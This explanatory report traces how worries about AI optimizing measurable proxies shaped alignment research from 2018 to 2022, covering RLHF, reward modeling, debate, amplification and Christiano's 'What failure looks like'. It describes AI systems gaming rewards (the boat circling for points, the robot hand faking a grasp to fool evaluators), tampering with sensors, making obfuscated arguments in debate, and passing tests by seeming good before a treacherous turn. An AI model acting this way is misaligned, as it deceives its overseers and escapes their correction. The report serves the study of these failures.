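# How the worry that AI optimizes what people can measure shaped alignment research, 2018 to 2022

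## The problem of training AI on what people can check

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it starts from the problem that developers train a system by scoring its behavior, but can score only what they can observe and judge. If the score leaves something out, the finished system may score well but do badly at what people wanted. This report calls this a measurement-limited failure.

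Between 2018 and 2022, several AI safety researchers wrote failure stories, scenarios of how things go wrong with advanced AI, in which failures of this kind do serious harm. The best known is Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019). Three lines of research developed in the same years. The first, recursive reward modeling, uses AI assistants to help people judge other AI systems. The second was a proposal to practice alignment on models that could already beat some group of people at a task. The third, sandwiching experiments, tests whether non-experts can supervise such a model well enough to satisfy experts. It isn't clear that the stories led to the research, because some of the research plans came before Christiano's story and the same few people often wrote both stories and plans.

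### Rewards, judges and proxies

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a program's behavior. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions, and the training procedure makes those that scored well more likely next time, much as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting comes to sit more often.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the example of scrambling an egg to show how hard it is to write a reward function for ordinary tasks, which don't come with a score as video games do. In the paper's method, people judge the AI's behavior, and a second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the AI to produce behavior that the reward model scores highly. People have to judge only a small part of the AI's behavior, because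 the reward model predicts how they would judge the rest.

In the 2017 experiments a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assigned each clip a total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and predicted that the person would prefer clip 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If one clip's reward is one point higher than another's, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73 percent. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusted the rewards until the predictions fitted the human choices. Meanwhile, the game-playing program learned from the current rewards and supplied new clips to compare.

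The method saved a lot of human time because people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's interactions with its environment. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Those comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

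A hand-written reward function and a reward model are both proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Homework marks are a proxy for learning, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how a student can exploit them by copying another student's answers.

### Failures that show and failures that pass inspection

The standard example of a bad proxy is a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored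 on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Anyone who watches the boat for ten seconds can see that it isn't racing. People can therefore catch the fault in the score and change the reward. Many known cases are like this. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of systems that satisfied the literal objective without doing what their designers intended.

Reward models can fail just as visibly. In one set of tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. When they gathered these comparisons only at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned from the reward model to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on endlessly. Fresh feedback during training fixes this, because a person shown an endless rally can see that something is missing.

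The simulated robot hand is a different matter, and it is the case to keep in mind. Its task was to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it from video. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that in the flat image it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators approved, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training reinforced the pose. (Later writers usually credit the example to the 2017 paper, but the description is in OpenAI's post and not in the paper's own text.)

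Training reinforces whatever behavior evaluators approve, and from that camera angle they approved a false grasp, so the program need not have intended any deception. The wider setup also favored appearances. In the paper's own experiments, contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison and were instructed to judge only what they saw in the clip.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. The fix was simple, but someone first had to know that the grasp was not real. More feedback on the original images would not have helped, because evaluators who couldn't judge depth would have kept making the same mistake. The researchers concluded in their post that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

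### What a flawed score does to quality

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the law with an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

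How much harm a flawed measure does depends on the flaw. For example, suppose an AI writes several answers to a question and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' real quality follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is that quality plus an error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 3. If quality and error are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or about 3.16.

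The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. So the winning score averages about 4.9 with 10 answers and 10.3 with 1,000. To find the winner's real quality, multiply its score by the share of the variance that comes from quality, a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state for this setting:

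$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(quality)}}{\mathrm{Var(quality)}+\mathrm{Var(error)}}=\frac{1}{1+9}=\frac{1}{10}.$$

Real quality therefore rises from about 0.5 to about 1.0. The judge sees a gain of more than five points, but only about a tenth of it is real. A perfect judge choosing among the same 1,000 answers would have picked one with a quality of about 3.2.

This result is disappointing but fairly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this form of Goodhart's law to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat because anyone who knows how loosely the measure tracks the goal can discount the scores accordingly. A judge who knew both standard deviations would divide every score by ten. The same answer would still score highest, but the judge would no longer expect too much of it.

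The problem is worse when making an answer look better lowers its quality, as when a writer makes it more convincing by dropping true qualifications. In the calculation, this makes the error negatively correlated with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the multiplier for correlated normal distributions as $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$, where $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. Its proof covers cases where quality varies more than the error, but the ratio comes from ordinary regression and applies here too. With $a=1$ and $b=9$, the multiplier is negative when the correlation is below −1/3, and choosing more strictly then gives worse answers.

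| Answers to choose from | Winning score, independent errors | Its real quality | Winning score, correlation −0.5 | Its real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 8.6 | −0.6 |

With bell curves, then, quality falls only where the things that make an answer look better also make it worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a different distribution, in which errors are independent of quality, usually small and very occasionally enormous. As selection gets stricter, quality at first rises, then sinks back to the average, because the top score now almost always belongs to an answer with an enormous error, and such errors are equally likely in good and bad answers. They estimate that even a proxy that correlates 0.99 with the goal can become counterproductive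 when one keeps less than the top 14 percent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how much the content would hook the user. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The version with the best measured score got 986 on the true goal, while the best version available got 56,539. They stress that the simulation is a toy, but it shows that the version with the best measured score can do poorly on the true goal even when the two correlate strongly overall.

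Optimizing an AI against a real reward model first raises the quality of its answers and then lowers it. Pushing a model so far toward a high proxy score that real quality levels off or falls is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured both the rise and the fall, and concluded that independent bell-curve noise could not fully explain them, since quality would then have kept rising. They mainly suspected that training pushes the AI toward answers unlike any the reward model has learned from. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

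The simple picture of picking a winner from noisy scores has still held up surprisingly well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Quality improved as it would if one were choosing among draws from a bell curve using noisy judgments. The gain was limited by either the optimization pressure or the number of comparisons, whichever was the tighter constraint, so optimizing harder against the same comparisons eventually brings no further improvement.

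### From too expensive to check to impossible to judge

Amodei and colleagues named the supervision problem scalable oversight, but they meant something narrower than most people who now use the term. They were concerned with objectives that take too much effort to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It could check by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every piece of litter. A user could judge the job by inspecting the office for a few hours, but training needs far more judgments than users could make this way. It therefore relies on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt.

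People can check only a limited amount of what an AI does, and the 2016 proposals were ways to make that checking go further. In the main one, the program sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, and must learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward and when to trust them. One suggested experiment was to reveal the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts and see whether learning suffered. The RLHF experiments a year later did well by this standard, using human feedback on under 1 percent of interactions. But the same project also produced the robot hand, and no amount of checking would have corrected it while the evaluators could not see depth.

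"Scalable oversight" gradually came to refer mainly to that second difficulty. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), were already aiming at domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that with a sufficiently capable AI, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than human effort, because people can no longer tell whether the system is deceiving them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

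The two problems differ in whether more money would help. With more money, a developer who has too few checks can hire more checkers. But if the checkers cannot tell good work from bad, hiring more people like them adds more of the same errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps the 2016 definition but adds that people may give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

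The budget for human oversight is still a problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that even if AI assistance lets people judge any single action of a powerful system, judging all of them will cost too much. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, includes both cost and complexity under the term "scalable oversight", and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions together. Others read the later meaning back into the 2016 paper. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, credits Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise AI whose abilities exceed what evaluators can assess. Dating the worry by the first appearance of the phrase therefore puts it too early.

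### How to tell whether a story influenced an agenda

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a failure story changed what researchers did: dates, citations, participants' own accounts, and money.

Publication dates are much better evidence against influence than for it. Leike and colleagues published their plan in November 2018, so a story published in 2019 cannot have prompted it. But a plan published after a story may have been under way for years. Publication dates also leave out drafts and conversations, which matter in a field this small. Christiano co-wrote the 2016 paper on scalable oversight and the 2017 paper on human preferences before he wrote "What failure looks like", so the research and the story may both come from an older idea.

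A citation shows that authors knew a work and thought it worth naming. It is stronger evidence of influence when it explains why they chose a problem or designed a test a certain way. Gao and colleagues cite two long arguments about AI catastrophe from 2022, by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, at the end of their review of related work. The citations support a sentence about why misalignment could be disastrous, and the experiments would make just as much sense without them.

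Participants sometimes say where an idea came from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states in a footnote that its discussion of learning from occasional rewards draws heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors. This is about as direct as such evidence gets. Recollections written years later, such as Christiano's account of his views in 2015, deserve more caution because people remember their reasons as tidier than they were, though they may be the only ones who know them.

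Funding shows interest in a problem more reliably than a citation does, because a funder who names the problem in a call for proposals, or a laboratory that hires a team to work on it, commits money that could have been spent elsewhere. But applicants can describe work they already planned to do in the funder's preferred terms, so a grant is stronger evidence of the funder's priorities than of the researcher's.

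## 2018: plans to help people judge work they cannot check alone

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three plans for supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided. In debate (May), two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification (October), a person answers hard questions by giving easier ones to copies of an AI, and the AI then learns from the result. In recursive reward modeling (November), AI assistants help a person score another AI's work. "What failure looks like" appeared in March 2019, so it could not have prompted any of these plans.

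### Recursive reward modeling

Ordinary reward modeling works when a person can look at a result and tell whether it is good. Leike and colleagues listed kinds of work where people often can't. Machine code is too technical for most people, a company's computer network is too complex, and a new gene's effects on an ecosystem may not appear for a long time.

Their proposal was to train a series of agents (AI systems that take actions), each of which helps people judge the next:

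1. Developers use RLHF to train agent 1 on a task simple enough for a person to judge without help.
2. Agent 1 helps the person judge agent 2, which is learning a harder task. It might summarize a long document, supply background facts or solve a small problem that the person hands over.
3. These assisted judgments train a new reward model, which agent 2 learns to satisfy.
4. The process repeats, with agent $k-1$ helping the person judge agent $k$.

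Agent $k-1$ helps people evaluate agent $k$'s work but never has to do that work itself. Suppose an AI is learning to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every score would take a person far too long. An assistant could summarize the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these things without being able to write a good novel, so developers could train the assistant with ordinary reward modeling. In another of the paper's examples, one AI runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second acts as peer reviewer.

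Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers judge only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. If everyone is good at their job, the company can do work that no single employee could do or even evaluate.

The plan assumes that an AI can learn what people intend accurately enough from examples, even when nobody can write the intention down. Machine learning systems had already learned fuzzy concepts this way, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The plan also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

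They support the assumption about judging with an analogy from logic. It can take a computer extremely long to find a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Logicians write such a problem as $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ that passes the test $\varphi$". The AI supplies $x$ and the person applies the test. With one assistant the problem becomes

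$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y).$$

This says that there is a piece of work $x$ that passes for every response $y$ from the assistant, such as a claim that $x$ has a fault. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every". Nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about has this form, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But "for every $y$" covers all possible objections, including any that a real assistant cannot find.

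The person also has to divide up the judging without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, for instance, the reward model may score a plagiarized novel as highly as an original one. That would be the kind of measurement-limited failure the method is meant to prevent. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose what to check and another could look for omissions.

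### Whether mistakes accumulate

Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. Suppose that each level makes 2 percent of judgments wrong and nothing later corrects them. After ten levels the share of wrong judgments is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18,$$

or about 18 percent, and after fifty levels it is about 64 percent. Now suppose that each level also catches half of the mistakes it inherits. The share then settles at just under 4 percent, however many levels there are. So the plan can tolerate a fair number of mistakes as long as later levels correct some of them. The paper suggests using several agents at once or training agents to look for mistakes. If developers could keep errors within bounds, they could argue for the safety of the whole series step by step: agent 1 is aligned, and an aligned agent always helps to produce another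 aligned agent.

The calculation optimistically treats mistakes as random. Training pushes an agent toward whatever the reward model overrates, so a rare mistake can determine most of what the agent does. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers took a fully trained reward model, stopped updating it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

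The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games have a built-in score, which research papers and business plans lack. Leike and colleagues call this kind of exploit possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. One of their main remedies is to keep collecting human judgments during training, which worked for the endless Pong rallies. It would also work for the Atari agent, but not for the robot hand.

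### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and each system learns to win. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, two systems called Alice and Bob are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the answer, not everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

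A short debate can settle a large question in this way. Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the prime numbers below a billion, and Bob knows it. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where the count is wrong. After about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it takes.

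*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the judge needs to read very little. In the debate it describes, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the calculation has $s$ elementary steps, the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a mistake if there is one.

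The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and, when the pixels were random, named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and without that rule the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4 percent. The result is encouraging about the game but is weak evidence about people, who came into the experiments later. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might side with whatever they already believed, and that a much stronger debater could tell lies its opponent couldn't refute.

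In amplification, the person helps produce the answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person who splits a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the AI and combines the replies. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first its replies are random, so the person has to do everything. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it learns to answer those too.

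They tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a fixed program instead of a person to split up the questions. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments didn't test whether people can split up real problems.

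The three plans are closely related. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification in which the AI learns from scores rather than by copying answers. The AI can therefore find its own way to do the task, and the person and the assistants only have to recognize good work. The agents could also be copies of one model playing against each other, which would make the method similar to debate.

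### The failures these researchers had in mind

Leike and colleagues say on their first page that performance on most real-world tasks is "not easily measurable". They mean only that tasks such as ordering food, answering emails and running a business don't come with a score. This differs from the later worry in "What failure looks like", since people can usually tell whether the right food arrived.

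Many of the paper's examples are also exploits that people can see. Agents take advantage of bugs in a simulator, or score well on the reward model for an Atari game while losing the game itself. A flaw in *Super Mario World* lets players run their own code, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. The worry about work that people can't judge appears mainly in the part on recursion, where Leike and colleagues cite the amplification paper for the point that unaided people can't supervise such tasks. The citation is good evidence of influence, because the cited point is the reason the method needs assistants.

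The amplification paper is much closer to the later failure stories. Christiano and his coauthors take users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. They warn that an AI that maximizes reported satisfaction might maintain "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and that on a large scale this could lead to "systemic crashes". They wrote this five months before Christiano's story.

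In March 2018, a year before the story, Christiano described a powerful but unsafe hypothetical AI to use as a benchmark. He reasoned that a safe AI would have to perform nearly as well, or competition would push people toward the unsafe one. The benchmark AI predicts what its sensors will show after each possible series of actions, then searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest on a reward model.

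Once the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, people can judge them only by whether the predicted observations look good. The AI can then get a high score by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and Christiano expected the second to be much easier. For example, the AI might secretly work with an outside hacker who tampers with a sensor. The robot hand did the same kind of thing on a much smaller scale, but adding white lines to the picture wouldn't solve the problem here.

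He considered two ways for people to give better scores and thought neither would work. They could check that humans were still in control, but the AI could take control while making it look as if humans still had it. Or they could judge whether the resulting world was good, but they would have to evaluate an entire future from what they saw on a screen. He also feared that training would produce networks that had somewhat wrong goals and had learned to appear helpful, and that many such systems might fail at once.

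Christiano hoped that amplification would help make a safe version of this AI, so by early 2018 his argument already included both the failure and the plan. In an interview that year he gave a simpler example, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything the AI could do that they don't understand. He thought competition would put those who refused at a serious disadvantage. He also warned of a world increasingly optimized for profits, clicks and time spent on websites, but not for good policies or for working out what people want.

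The worry behind the 2019 story helps explain these plans, even though the story came later. Christiano was already describing AI that looks good to its judges while he was working on debate and amplification, and Leike and colleagues built on both.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The main objection to these plans came from people working on them. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. They had found rules to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. But they had no rule against what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater built a long argument containing a mistake and neither debater knew where it was.

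The honest debater can then say only that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If one of a thousand steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and otherwise can't tell the bad argument from a good one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that it has no smaller factors because it has none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, but can't say which half of the argument is false without learning something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. A judge might see through this trick because the honest proof is so much simpler. But Barnes and Christiano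 found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics questions they used.

The dishonest debater can follow a general method. They pick a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They assume the claim, argue that it supports their answer, and then repeat the process to defend the claim. After ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly rests on a false premise, but neither debater knows which one it is.

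Irving and others had noticed years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. Experts also know a great deal that they can't prove to a layperson step by step, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up over years. An honest expert may be right to feel 90 percent sure and still have no argument short enough for the judge to check.

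Barnes and Christiano thought that the problem limits amplification as well as debate. It also threatens recursive reward modeling when the assistant has to find a flaw. The logical formula covers every possible objection, but a person who relies on an assistant hears only the objections the assistant can find. The problem is less serious for an assistant that summarizes a plot than for one that has to find the single bad step in a long proof.

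### Attempts to repair debate

One reply was to avoid repeatedly splitting claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one can use vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. An AI that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own computation is short. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needed.

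Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the step of splitting a claim into subclaims but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, does the splitting. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

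In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks in each round whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave for the claim above them. Alice wins points if they are off in the direction she predicted and loses the same number if they aren't. If she says Bob's probability was right, she gets nothing. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. The stakes more than double each round, so one win outweighs all earlier losses. If they triple, for example, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 points, or 39 together, and the fourth is worth 81.

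Suppose Alice has used an obfuscated argument. Bob can't find the flaw, but he can give probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the true ones. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so her guesses about his errors are no better than chance, and on average she earns about nothing. Code review is similar. A reviewer faced with a huge, messy program can say it probably has a bug somewhere and ask for tests, without finding the bug.

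But Bob can use the same doubts against an honest argument. If a correct proof has 1,000 steps and Bob gives each an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole proof appears only 37 percent likely to be right. The method therefore works only if Alice can find what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, because its conclusion still stands if one of them fails. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol stays safe by rejecting them even if they are correct, which makes it less useful.

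In an earlier version of the paper, the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three coauthors found and fixed it, and the corrected version of July 2026 keeps both the guarantee against dishonest provers and the limitation on honest provers.

Barnes praised the mathematics, but in her reply to the 2025 announcement she wrote that the result shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up tasks. Irving agreed. She later added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she had started from. It had always been possible to stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was to accept the honest ones. The remaining hopes she saw were that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, or that someone might design a protocol that can detect whether the debaters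 would know where a flaw was.

Barnes seems right about this, since the original complaint was that judges can't tell two kinds of argument apart, and prover-estimator debate is designed on the assumption that they can't. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

It is also unclear whether training would lead AI systems to play the game as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator. The questions were about long reading passages, and larger models replaced the human judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size wasn't the only problem, because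 an honest strategy can be the best one in theory without training reaching it. That is plausible, but their model was so small that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that developers would want to supervise.

A newer objection applies even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among several true arguments and ways of framing them, and can use that choice for its own purposes. They study a version of debate that tolerates small errors in the debaters' probabilities. A debater can shift each probability slightly up or down and still win, and the pattern of shifts gives the judge information unrelated to the question. Each round conveys only a little, but the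 total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which leaves less room for these shifts but takes more of the judge's time.

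## 2019: the story in "What failure looks like"

In 2018 Christiano had described a single AI that scores well by looking good to its judges. On 17 March 2019 he published *What failure looks like*, a story about a whole society that comes to rely on such systems (Christiano, 2019). He contrasted it with the usual image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. He expected failure to look more ordinary, at least at first.

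The story assumes that people have failed at intent alignment, or building AI that tries to do what they want. It also assumes that AI spreads through the economy over some years, because a very sudden advance would look more like the usual image of AI catastrophe. Christiano didn't think this future was the most likely one, and wrote in the comments that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

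### Goals that trial and error can reach

Part I of the post begins with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behavior and search for whatever would get his vote. But a friend who wants to help Bob decide *whether* to vote for Alice can't use these methods, because no quick test shows whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. The friend has to understand the question, and even knowing what to learn from new evidence takes some understanding.

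A campaign that finds out each night which messages worked can run about 1,460 rounds of tests during a four-year term. An adviser who waits until the end of the term to see whether Bob chose well gets only one result, and will struggle to tell how much of it Alice caused.

Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
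| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

People already find the goals on the left easier to pursue, and Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap. By machine learning he means methods that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many actions and take the one they predict will work. Both need a way to tell what works, so they speed up progress toward goals that can be measured quickly and do much less for the others. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this kind of reasoning to lose influence to reasoning that developers have refined by trial and error, until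 measurable goals determine where society goes.

### How the proxies come apart

In Christiano's story, people try to get the benefits of AI by having it pursue proxies for what they care about. At first this works, since a company often makes more profit by serving its customers better. Eventually, he suggests, making a profit mostly means manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who want to use their wealth for some purpose end up surrounded by advisers who falsely convince them that they are having an effect. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints, so people feel safe when they are not. Legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

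For a while people notice such things and improve the proxies or ban particular abuses. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, imagined an AI that lowers reported crime by making the report form longer. He thought officials would soon see this, and would have to correct the AI many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed. Hobson found this reassuring because it would give people plenty of practice. But these corrections also remove the obvious tricks and leave the subtle ones.

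A stronger search could defeat corrections that used to work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI finds 100 ways to lower reported crime by preventing crime and 900 that only lower the reports. Officials catch 95 percent of the false methods, so 45 remain, or about 31 percent of the methods still in use. Now suppose a better AI finds 100 times as many false methods but no new honest ones. If officials still catch 95 percent, 4,500 false methods remain, or about 98 percent of those in use. To get back down to 45, officials would have to catch 99.95 percent. The calculation assumes that honest methods run out first. Christiano's argument depends on the same assumption, but he doesn't prove it, and a better AI might also find new ways to prevent crime.

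Christiano calls the outcome of this story "going out with a whimper." Correcting the proxies eventually becomes too complicated for people, so they hand the job to AI, which learns it by trial and error against some other measurable goal. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers can reasonably argue that AI systems are no worse than corporate lobbyists or corrupt officials. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

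Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that wants influence has a reason to do well because people will then rely on it more. Testing for good behavior can make matters worse, since a system can pass by seeming good. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. The systems might then gain more from a breakdown than from cooperation, and generals might find that their orders have no effect. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang." One reader, Zack M. Davis, recognized it as a treacherous turn spread across many systems instead of one. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while people can correct it and acts against them once they can't.

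Christiano says that none of the concerns in the post are new. He thanks Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, for sharpening the contrast between persuading someone and helping them find the truth, but he cites no earlier work. A reviewer called niplav later complained that it was unclear whether Christiano was summarizing published texts or ideas that people around him already shared. Someone who worked on the problem after March 2019 may therefore have learned of it from a source other than the post.

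### Videos that "still look fine"

Dylan Matthews wrote about the post for Vox and presented Part I as a story of human irrelevance, not quite extinction. Christiano thought the article described Part I more accurately than Part II. Matthews had taken "influence" to mean influence over people, such as a startup founder needs over investors. Christiano meant power more broadly, with control of the military as a central example, and wrote that he should change the word. He also disagreed with the article's suggestion that the trouble comes from AI getting worse at its intended task. He worried instead that AI systems much more capable than people would end up in conflict with them.

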